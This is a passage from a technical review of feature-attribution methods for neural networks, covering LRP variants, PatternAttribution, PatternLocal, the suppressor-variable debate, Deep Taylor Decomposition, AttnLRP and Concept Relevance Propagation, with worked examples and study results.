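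Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps for each test image with and without the watermark. They tested LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta, using the settings from the 2019 study *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, as well as Deconv, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They took the absolute values of the scores and compared their average in the watermark's area with their average over the whole image.

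This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever set the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 67% of the variation in the ratio for LRP-epsilon and 54% for LRP-alpha-beta. Whether the training set was confounded or balanced explained only 3% for either rule. If heatmaps showed what a network had learned, the ratio should have been highest for the confounded networks. It was slightly higher for them than for the balanced networks, but it was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark.

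A further experiment reversed the colour coding, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, which changes neither the picture nor the difficulty of the task. With LRP-epsilon, adding the watermark now lowered the relevance of its area instead of raising it. LRP-epsilon is close to gradient times input, so a bright watermark gets higher scores when bright pixels have high values. LRP-alpha-beta still tended to give the watermark more relevance, which suggests this method responds more to edges.

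The second study changed the lightness of whole photographs, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded set, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. In the balanced set, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter brighter. For both versions of LRP, the share of relevance that went to the lightness channel rose for brighter images and fell for darker ones, whether training used the confounded or the balanced set.

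Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on how much a feature stands out, and much less on what the network has learned. The results for the balanced networks are good evidence for this, since the watermark hardly affected their accuracy but still received twice the average relevance. The other two comparisons are weaker evidence. Watermarks lowered the AUROC of the networks trained without them from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87, so some of the relevance there may correctly describe the network. For the confounded networks, a missing watermark was also evidence, which LRP often can't show.

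Taking absolute values may also have exaggerated the effect. If a balanced network cancels the watermark internally, LRP will assign it positive and negative scores, like $e$ and $-e$ in the two-input example. These scores would largely cancel in a signed total over the watermark's area, but their absolute values add up. The study also used only one kind of convolutional network and did not tune the methods' parameters.

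Despite these reservations, the study weakens one of the best-known arguments for heatmaps. The horse classifier from the first section relied on a copyright tag, and LRP marked the tag. But the 2026 results suggest that LRP might have marked it even if the classifier had not used it. A more reliable check is to add or remove the tag and see whether the output changes.

### Learning a pattern for each neuron

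Kindermans and colleagues proposed PatternNet and PatternAttribution to fix this failure. PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights with a pattern learned from data, and PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by that pattern. Both give the correct answer for the two-input example.

A ReLU makes the estimation more complicated. Because it blocks negative values, a neuron only needs to cancel distractors in inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated one pattern for inputs that activate the neuron and another for the rest. The pattern for active inputs is

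$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x\hat{y}] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]}{w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x\hat{y}] - w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the neuron's value before the ReLU and $\mathbb{E}_+$ is an average over inputs for which this value is positive. If the relation between input and output is linear, the formula reduces to the earlier one. For VGG-16, the estimation took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each heatmap required only one backward pass.

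A test on ImageNet photographs compared the methods by replacing 9×9-pixel patches with their average colour, starting with the patch each method scored highest. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a wide margin, when PatternAttribution with the two-part pattern ranked the patches. The single linear pattern, which also solves the two-input example, did worse than LRP-0. So solving the linear case doesn't guarantee a better explanation of a deep network.

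Removing a suppressor also harms a model's predictions, so the patch test doesn't show that PatternAttribution succeeded because it ignored suppressors. The heatmaps were visibly clearer, but Sixt and colleagues later found that the heatmaps of both pattern methods converge towards the same picture for every class. In a deep network, PatternAttribution may therefore reduce the noise that LRP-0 shows but lose class information that LRP-0 keeps.

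### Patterns for one region of the data

A single pattern per neuron describes the training data as a whole. In a non-linear problem, the relevant features may differ from one input to the next. PatternLocal, from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore estimates a new pattern for each input. It first uses a method such as LIME to approximate the model near that input by a linear function with weights $w$. It then takes training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates

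$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, \tilde{y}]}{\mathrm{var}[\tilde{y}] + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde{y} = w^\top x,$$

where $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate when there are few examples. To reduce the amount of data required, the method can work with groups of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, instead of single pixels.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with a non-linear version of the two-input example. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a noise term $d$ produce three inputs:

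$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The class depends on the sign of $s_1s_2$, which a model can recover as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The third input, $x_3$, is a suppressor. For $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 3$ and $d = 1$, the gradient of this product is (3, 1, −2), so a gradient-based explanation ranks the suppressor above $x_2$ by magnitude. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the data gives (3, 1, 0).

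The published proof that the suppressor always gets zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method is supposed to give more weight to nearby examples. With all variances equal to 1 and a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1, the scores in this example are in the ratio 4 : 2 : −1. With a very narrow weighting, the examples spread about equally in every direction, and the result approaches the original gradient. The method therefore has a trade-off between removing suppressors and describing the model's behaviour near one input.

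On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly did better than the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid problems. But in the rigid problem with smoothed backgrounds, it was no better than edge detectors and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise in the XOR problem. The other methods deteriorated while PatternLocal remained stable, which is good evidence that it reduces the effect of suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues did not test LRP.

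Results were less favourable on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two error measures, and better heatmaps score lower on both. Distance measures how far the relevance would have to move to match the lesions, and misplaced relevance is the share of relevance outside them. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Misplaced relevance, all scores | Distance, top scores | Misplaced relevance, top scores |
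| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

When all scores counted, PatternLocal was slightly better than LIME but worse than Integrated Gradients and even the edge detector. With only the top scores, it had the smallest distance, but 83% of its relevance fell outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients misplaced 54% on average, though its results varied widely between scans. Part of PatternLocal's error comes from superpixels, which don't follow the outlines of the lesions.

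The comparison also gave PatternLocal an advantage it would not have in ordinary use. Gjølbye and colleagues chose its settings, including how strongly to favour nearby examples, by comparing its heatmaps with the known correct answers on a validation set. They tuned LIME and two other methods the same way, but several methods had no settings to tune. Real applications have no known correct answers to compare with, and the trade-off in the three-input example shows how much the choice of settings can matter.

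PatternLocal also needs enough representative training data near each input, and the same position must mean roughly the same thing in every example. Brain scans taken from a standard angle meet the second condition reasonably well, but ordinary photographs usually don't, because a dog can appear anywhere in the picture.

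## Is there an agreed standard for a correct heatmap?

There is no agreed standard, even for the linear model $x_1 - x_2$ when the second input contains only noise. Kindermans and colleagues would give that input a score of zero. Others object that changing the second input alone changes the output, so an accurate account of the model must give it a nonzero score.

### Importance as a link to the target

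Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the critics' minimum requirement the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features associated with the target. The property doesn't specify how large a score should be or require a non-zero score for every associated feature. Any method that gives a suppressor a non-zero score, including LRP, lacks the property.

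Haufe and colleagues argue that people use the scores in ways that assume a real connection between the highlighted feature and the target, which a suppressor doesn't have. For example, a radiologist checks whether a model used the right tissue, a geneticist searches for unknown associations, and a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change.

They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor in the ordinary sense. In the two-input example, $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = e$. If the noise $e$ rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1, but the output stays the same because the weight of −1 on $x_2$ cancels the noise.

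The property causes problems when features matter only in combination. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of two independent coin flips and a target that is 1 when the coins differ. The coins together determine the target, but neither is associated with it alone, so under the property neither may receive a score. Yet Haufe and colleagues themselves include diseases that depend on interactions between several genes among the things attribution methods are supposed to uncover. The XOR images in XAI-TRIS, a benchmark created by some of the same researchers, have the same structure as the coin example. If bright and dark shapes are equally common, no single pixel is associated with the class, but the benchmark counts the shapes as the correct answer.

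One could instead test whether a feature is associated with the target once the other features are known. Both coins would pass, but so would the suppressor, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. Because a coin and a suppressor get the same results on both tests, telling them apart requires knowing more about how the data arose.

### Importance as an effect on the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the best case for the opposing view. They distinguish an object's true features from the values the algorithm receives as inputs. In the world, the target may cause the features, or a hidden factor may cause several features at once, but in the algorithm the inputs cause the output. They conclude that to measure the effect of one input, we should set it to a chosen value and let the others vary as they normally do, ignoring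 its correlation with them.

Janzing and colleagues wrote about SHAP, but their argument also covers suppressors. Suppose the second sensor breaks and reports 0 instead of 2. The model receives (3, 0) instead of (3, 2) and outputs 3 instead of 1. An engineer who had seen a score of zero for that sensor would have had no warning that its failure could change the output.

Wilming and colleagues would object that the two inputs are correlated and can't change independently. The target in this example lies between −1 and 1, so the input (3, 0) never occurs in valid data, and the model's response to it reveals little about normal use. That is a good objection if we want to know how the model behaves on ordinary data, but not if we want to know what happens when a sensor fails or someone tampers with an input.

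Janzing and colleagues also show that taking correlations in the data into account can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. SHAP measures how the expected output changes as features become known. If it accounts for the correlation, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The second input then gets a score of 0.25, although the function doesn't depend on it. If SHAP doesn't account for the correlation, the score is zero.

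This example counts against one version of SHAP, but not against the statistical association property, which allows a score for $x_2$ without requiring one. PatternAttribution, which multiplies weights by patterns, satisfies both sides' demands for a zero. It gives zero to the ignored input because the weight is zero, and to the suppressor because the pattern entry is zero. Wilming and colleagues similarly suggest keeping only features that both an attribution method and a statistical test select, though this would still leave out the broken sensor.

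Axioms don't provide an agreed standard either. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a total satisfies certain conditions. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point out that researchers have applied this result to models in several ways, which treat the model and the training data differently. The theorem guarantees a single answer only within each of these ways, so they can give different answers from one another.

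### Auditing a model or learning about the world

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. The paper compares two versions of SHAP on linear models. The interventional version ignores correlations between features, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, and gives feature $i$ a score of $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ is its average. The observational version accounts for the correlations.

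Their first experiment used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is expected because the interventional score, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, is exactly the amount by which the model's log odds change when a feature moves to its average. The result applies only to the bank's model, since changing a number on the form does not necessarily make an applicant more likely to repay.

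The second experiment was about discovery. Chen and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had dropped. The interventional scores were about as useful when the researchers used a different linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

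Observational SHAP is "true to the data" in this sense but lacks the statistical association property, because it can still credit a suppressor, as the formulas in the previous section showed. Raskutti and colleagues therefore distinguish five kinds of relevance and reject the idea that any one is universally correct. The table applies all five to the two-input example, assuming that the target influences the first input and not the reverse.

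| Kind of relevance | Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Does the output change if only this input changes? | Yes | Yes |
| Marginal | Is the feature by itself associated with the target? | Yes | No |
| Conditional | Does it add information once the other input is known? | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based | Does the best possible prediction get worse without it? | Yes | Yes |
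| Causal | Would changing the feature in the world change the target? | No | No |

The last row matters for anyone who wants to act on a heatmap. Even $x_1$, which gets all the credit under the critics' standard, is only an effect of the target, so changing it wouldn't change the target. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe their property as necessary but not sufficient.

Chen and colleagues consider the model-based standard best for most uses of explainable AI, including explaining a loan decision to an applicant. Haufe and colleagues reply that audits also need information about the data. Suppose an employer's test score equals ability plus an effect of the applicant's sex, $x_1 = y + e$, and a second input records that effect, $x_2 = e$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers ability, and its output is independent of sex. If an auditor sees relevance on $x_2$ and removes that input, the model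 outputs $y + e$, which does depend on sex. Clark and colleagues similarly argue that a network that uses a watermark only to cancel noise isn't taking a shortcut, and that stopping it from using the watermark could make it less accurate.

Whether the employer's original model is fair depends on the definition. Raskutti and colleagues match several definitions of fairness to kinds of relevance. The model satisfies demographic parity, which requires the output to be independent of the protected attribute. It fails individual fairness, which they interpret as requiring the output to stay the same when only that attribute changes. An auditor checking for individual fairness needs a model-based score, which LRP-0 provides for this linear model, while one checking for demographic parity needs data on how the outputs vary between groups.

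Data-based scores can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature it doesn't use, which model-based scores can't. Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 people to train a model that predicted mortality from four features, excluding body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, but observational SHAP gave it some importance because it was correlated with features that the model did use. The same approach could show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers had excluded, although simple correlations could show this too.

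Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method. LRP's developers provided a mathematical theory for their rules, but only after they had introduced the original method.

### Root points in Deep Taylor Decomposition

For an input $x$, Deep Taylor Decomposition expands a function around a reference point $\tilde{x}$, called a root point because the function is usually zero there:

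$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one input. If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the terms add up to the output. The theory applies this expansion layer by layer, and each propagation rule corresponds to a way of choosing root points.

For the model $x_1 - x_2$, every point with two equal coordinates is a root. With the input (3, 2) and the root $(r, r)$, the relevance is $(3 - r,\; r - 2)$:

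| Root point | Relevance | How one could arrive at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (3, −2) | LRP-0 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 0) | Z-plus, or using the distractor as the root |
| (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | The root nearest to the input |
| (3, 3) | (0, 1) | Changing only the second input |

The theory therefore can't settle the dispute over suppressors. One root point gives the critics' answer, another gives the suppressor a large negative score, and a third gives the suppressor all the credit.

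### What the theory permits

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines how far the theory restricts the choice of root point in ReLU networks. These networks consist of many linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. The Taylor expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input.

This can rule out even the origin as an expansion point. A neuron that computes $\max(0, x - 1)$ outputs 2 for $x = 3$ and 0 for $x = 0$. But its slope at 0 is also 0, so an expansion around that point predicts 0 for $x = 3$ instead of 2. Deep Taylor Decomposition originally required biases of zero or below to guarantee that the origin was a root, and this neuron's bias of $-1$ meets that condition.

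The developers had hoped that working layer by layer would avoid the difficulties of expanding the whole network at once, including its noisy gradient. Sixt and Landgraf proved that this approach doesn't enlarge the regions where root points may lie. They also calculated the root points that the usual rules imply, using 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary for them to be in the same region. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so comparing the two couldn't explain the output. These results disprove a general guarantee, but a test on one small untrained network doesn't show how often the rules break the condition in trained networks.

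Suppose the root points do meet the condition. If they also stay constant within each region, the relevance takes the form

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With a root point of zero that has no relevance, this is gradient times input. The theory then leads back to LRP-0 and the noisy heatmaps that it was supposed to improve on.

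If the root points may depend on the input, the theory permits any explanation. In the two-input model, the root $(x_2, x_2)$ gives $(x_1 - x_2,\; 0)$ for every example, which assigns all the relevance to the informative input, while the root $(x_1, x_1)$ gives $(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$, which assigns it all to the noise. Setting both coordinates of the root to $x_1 - a$ gives the first input any desired score $a$ and the second input the rest. All these points are valid roots because a linear model has only one region. Deeper networks allow still more freedom, because the way a root point changes with its layer's input also affects the relevance in the layer below.

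A derivation from Deep Taylor Decomposition is not evidence that a heatmap is correct, because the opposite heatmap can be derived too. This does not make any particular rule wrong. LRP-0 and z-plus are definite calculations, and researchers can test them without relying on the derivation.

LRP's developers don't appear to have replied directly to these proofs. In a 2019 overview that Sixt and Landgraf quote, they had advised users to examine the network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. This is sensible advice for making heatmaps readable, but it doesn't define what makes a heatmap correct. AttnLRP, published two years after the critique, still uses Deep Taylor Decomposition for some of its rules.

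In a more direct exchange about class insensitivity, Arras, Osman and Samek published a benchmark in 2022 based on questions about pictures of simple objects. Samek had helped develop LRP. Their standard was that relevance should fall on the objects each question is about. Z-plus did well, and they suggested that the convergence found in 2020 might matter only in extremely deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question changed the heatmap considerably, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", made no visible difference. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question can affect the heatmap even if those layers don't. A heatmap could therefore meet the benchmark's standard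 without showing why the network preferred one answer to another.

### Equivalent networks and leave-one-out scores

Implementation invariance is another proposed standard. It requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that AttnLRP violates it. The cause is its equal split of relevance between two multiplied activations. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, the result depends on which multiplication comes first:

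| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP for $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP for $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and measures how much the output falls. It is invariant because it uses only the network's outputs, but it requires a separate run for every feature.

You et al. tested the same effect on handwritten digits reduced to 14×14 pixels. They built two attention networks without a softmax, which shared their weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. The networks computed the same function, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so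 a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still disagree with another standard.

How serious the violation is depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which words influenced an answer has no reason to care about the order of multiplication, but someone who wants to edit a network's components needs an explanation of that particular implementation, at least for the hidden neurons.

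The softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this reordering, so You and colleagues studied that case separately. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older version of LRP that holds the attention weights fixed and so skips the softmax. They tested both methods on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, using two collections of film reviews, SST (short excerpts) and IMDB (longer texts). The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its deletion score. This score is higher when removing the lowest-ranked words first preserves the prediction and removing the highest-ranked words first destroys it.

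| Method | Correlation, SST | Deletion score, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but barely changed it on IMDB. When You and colleagues skipped it in only some layers, the gains were largest in the middle and later ones. They suspect that AttnLRP's linear approximation fails when attention is spread evenly, because small changes to the softmax's inputs then poorly predict the effect of removing a word. But CP-LRP also drops the equal split between attention weights and the values they multiply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the softmax. BERT is also old and small by current standards.

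Leave-one-out is itself a debatable standard. In the two-input model with input (3, 2), setting each input to zero in turn gives (3, −2), the same as LRP-0, so it credits the suppressor, which some would dispute. It also misses features that can replace each other. If either of two words is enough to make a review positive, removing just one changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. This may be why leave-one-out had a lower deletion score than both versions of LRP, and only about half their score on the longer IMDB reviews. Leave-one-out and the deletion test rank the methods differently, even though both measure how a model responds when words are removed.

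## Do concept-level explanations remove these limits?

A heatmap that marks a bird's head may not show whether the network responded to the colour of the eye, the shape of the beak or a red stripe. Concept-level explanations score concepts instead of pixels, where a concept is a human-recognisable pattern that a hidden unit, channel or direction in the network represents. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extended LRP to concepts. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) uses the same propagation rules as LRP, so it may also have the same limits.

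### How CRP works

CRP starts like LRP, with the logit of a chosen class. At a chosen hidden layer, it sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the ones the user has selected, and passes the rest down to the pixels. With LRP-0, the share that neuron $k$ in that layer sends to input $j$ is

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}\; m_k R_k,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 for neurons in a selected channel and 0 for all others. In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps or removes a channel at every position at once. Achtibat and colleagues mostly treat each channel as one concept, although they accept that several channels may encode a concept together.

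CRP produces a separate heatmap for each channel, showing, for example, the part of the "dog" score that passed through a "fur" channel. These heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap because every rule passes relevance on linearly. The split can still be informative. In one photograph of a dog, the "fur" channel had more relevance than the "eye" channel, but the fur relevance was spread over a large area, so the eye dominated the combined heatmap.

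The maps show where a channel detected something but not what it detected. To identify this, Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization, which searches a dataset for the images in which the channel had the highest relevance and shows the relevant part of each. The older approach picks the images that activate the channel most, and the two methods can suggest different labels for the same channel. For example, several channels of a VGG-16 network responded to a faint watermark in a photograph of a safe. The images with the highest activation suggested that these channels detect white strokes, while those with the highest relevance showed that the network uses the channels mainly for written characters.

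Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it could harm correct predictions.

People still have to guess the name of each concept. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels marked the animal's face, and it was unclear from the example images how those four channels differed.

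### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could tell from an explanation that a thick black border had influenced a prediction. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks. The first was trained on images that had the border only in 30 classes, and it learned to use the border. The second was trained on images that all had the border. Cropping the border lowered the first network's logit by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%. The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 to each explanation method. Each person judged 14 images, seven from each network.

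| Method | Influence correctly reported | No influence correctly reported | Accuracy | Self-rated clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | About 69% | About 48% | 58.3% | 67.7% |
| LRP | About 70% | About 44% | 56.6% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 70.7% |

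The first two figures for SHAP and LRP were calculated from their published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms). The same calculation reproduces the published rates for the other three methods.

People who saw LRP heatmaps wrongly reported that the border influenced the network in about 56% of the cases where it didn't. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that LRP sometimes put disproportionate relevance on the border even for the network that hadn't learned to use it. Similarly, in the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues, heatmaps marked a watermark whether or not the network relied on it. People also judged their own understanding poorly, since they rated LRP the clearest method and CRP the least clear.

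The CRP group had a large advantage, but the study can't show what caused it. Besides the separate heatmaps, this group saw example images and a suggested name for each concept, while the LRP group saw neither. A captioning program generated the names, and the researchers refined them where necessary. A name that mentioned a border or an edge would have nearly given away the answer. Participants also knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP helps people discover an unknown one. Each explanation covered a single class and an artefact visible in the image, so the study did not test class insensitivity, negative evidence or encoded absence.

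### Class information above and below the mask

The matrix argument for class insensitivity also applies to CRP. Let $r^{(c)}$ be the relevance that reaches the chosen hidden layer when the user explains class $c$. Let $M_m$ be the mask that keeps only channel $m$, and let $C$ be the product of the matrices for all layers below. The map for this channel and class is then

$$R^{(c,m)} = C\, M_m\, r^{(c)}.$$

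For a given image, only $r^{(c)}$ depends on the class. It also determines the concept ranking, because each channel's score is the sum of its entries in $r^{(c)}$. Whether the ranking is class-specific therefore depends on the rules above the hidden layer. The rules below that layer determine the detail in the maps.

Suppose that the hidden layer has a "whiskers" channel and a "snout" channel, with one neuron each, and that four layers with the earlier matrix $P$ lie between these channels and two neighbouring pixels. The whiskers and snout channels have relevances of 3 and −1 for "cat", and −1 and 4 for "dog".

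| Channel | Relevance for "cat" | Map for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Map for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whiskers | 3 | (1.72, 1.28) | −1 | (−0.57, −0.43) |
| Snout | −1 | (−0.57, −0.43) | 4 | (2.27, 1.73) |

The relevances are informative, since whiskers support "cat" and count against "dog". But once the maps are scaled to a total of 1, all four are about (0.57, 0.43). If $C$ has rank 1, every channel and every class has the same pixel pattern, differing only in strength and sign.

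Convolution again makes the convergence partly local, so each position in the hidden layer can have its own pixel pattern. Two channels have different maps if they respond in different parts of the image, but their maps share the same fine detail if they respond in the same place. A channel for brown colour would produce the same lines as a "fur" channel at the same position, so a "fur" map that traces individual hairs is not evidence that the channel detects hairs.

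For their VGG-16 and ResNet experiments, Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer. Many of their VGG-16 examples come from the last convolutional layer, which has only dense layers above it. The concept rankings there depend on the epsilon rule, which is signed, so they can be specific to the class. The detail in the maps is much less reliable because relevance passes down through z-plus layers to produce them.

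Their bird examples are more doubtful. The channels come from the middle of a ResNet34, and 16 convolutional layers separate them from the single dense layer. Z-plus may remove much of the class information before the relevance reaches these channels, although skip connections let some of it bypass the convolutions. Achtibat and colleagues note that LRP heatmaps nearly always mark a bird's head or upper body, whatever the species, and give this as a reason to separate the concepts. Class insensitivity could contribute to this pattern, and splitting the heatmap by channel would not correct this insensitivity.

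As with heatmaps, a user can check for this by comparing the concept rankings for two classes with their contributions at the final layer.

A concept can also be spread across several channels. Chormai and colleagues developed principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which looks for directions that combine many channels. If the relevance of each neuron is its activation $a_j$ times a factor $c_j$, PRCA finds the direction $u$ of length 1 that maximises the average of $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$ over a set of images. It then finds further directions at right angles to the first. A companion method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the relevant part of the layer into several subspaces that matter for different images.

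Both methods can separate concepts better than single channels do. But they leave the propagation below the hidden layer unchanged, so the fine detail has the same problem. PRCA also selects the directions with the most positive relevance, so strong evidence against the class ends up in the part it leaves out.

### Contrasting classes that share concepts

Even when the propagation rules keep the class information, two similar classes may depend on nearly the same concepts. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) gives the example of the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky. The method collects up to 60 images that the network assigns to a class and weights each position in a hidden layer by its DeepLIFT score, averaged over noisy copies. It then summarises the result as six concepts, illustrated with image crops. For both breeds, the crops showed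 mostly noses, eyes, ears and fur, and the two sets looked alike. When the researchers joined the six malamute crops into one image, the network assigned a probability of 0.14 to "malamute" and 0.37 to "Eskimo dog".

The convergence that affects z-plus doesn't affect DeepLIFT, so the likely cause is that the logits share evidence. Herdt and Otero Baguer trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden activations that support one breed from those that support the other. They then weighted the activations by the classifier's output instead of the attribution scores. Three of the six malamute concepts now showed dog feet on grass, grass alone and what looked like the tops of human heads. The joined crops raised the probability of "malamute" to 0.50.

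The network shouldn't use grass or people to tell the breeds apart. To test whether a person affected its predictions, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted one into 60 images that it had classified as huskies.

| Image | Probability of "husky" | Probability of "malamute" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person added | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black patch of the same shape added | 0.342 | 0.189 |

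The black patch had little effect, so covering part of the image can't explain the change. But the person came from an image the network had classified as a malamute, so other malamute features may have come with the person. The method also often failed with this network and layer, where the joined crops led to the intended class for only 22% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With a standard ResNet50 and its last convolutional layer, the figure was 94.1%, or 71.0% when the crops came only from images the network had assigned to other classes.

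Two classes can also share all their parts and differ only in how those parts are arranged. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which uses CRP to find concepts and then learns logical rules about their spatial relations. For example, a rule might classify an image as "teapot" rather than "vase" because the spout is to the right of the handle. That rule would cover only images of teapots that face right, not the whole class. CoReX uses the epsilon rule and keeps the signs of the concept scores, so painted flowers, for example, can count against "teapot". The learned rules add evidence about spatial relations that a heatmap can't express, but they are a separate model trained to imitate the network. Even if their predictions match the network's, the network itself may not compare the positions of spouts and handles.

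### Evidence against a class

CRP makes its clearest improvement in showing negative evidence. Achtibat and colleagues studied four channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons or keys. Channels 7 and 94 represent round buttons, channel 357 represents the layout of a typical keyboard, and channel 446 is most useful for typewriters. Their activations were partly similar on the same photograph, so a user who looked only at activations might have considered them redundant. The relevance scores told them apart:

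| Channel | Explaining "remote control" | Explaining "laptop" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 94, round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357, keyboard layout | Negative | Positive |
| 446, typewriter keys | About zero | Zero or weakly negative |

Each column is for a photograph of the class in its label. An ordinary heatmap sums the channels, so in the laptop photograph, positive relevance from the keyboard layout can cancel negative relevance from round buttons at the same pixels. CRP shows the two separately. The signs of these concept scores are also easier to interpret than those of single pixels, because each belongs to a named pattern and has passed through fewer layers.

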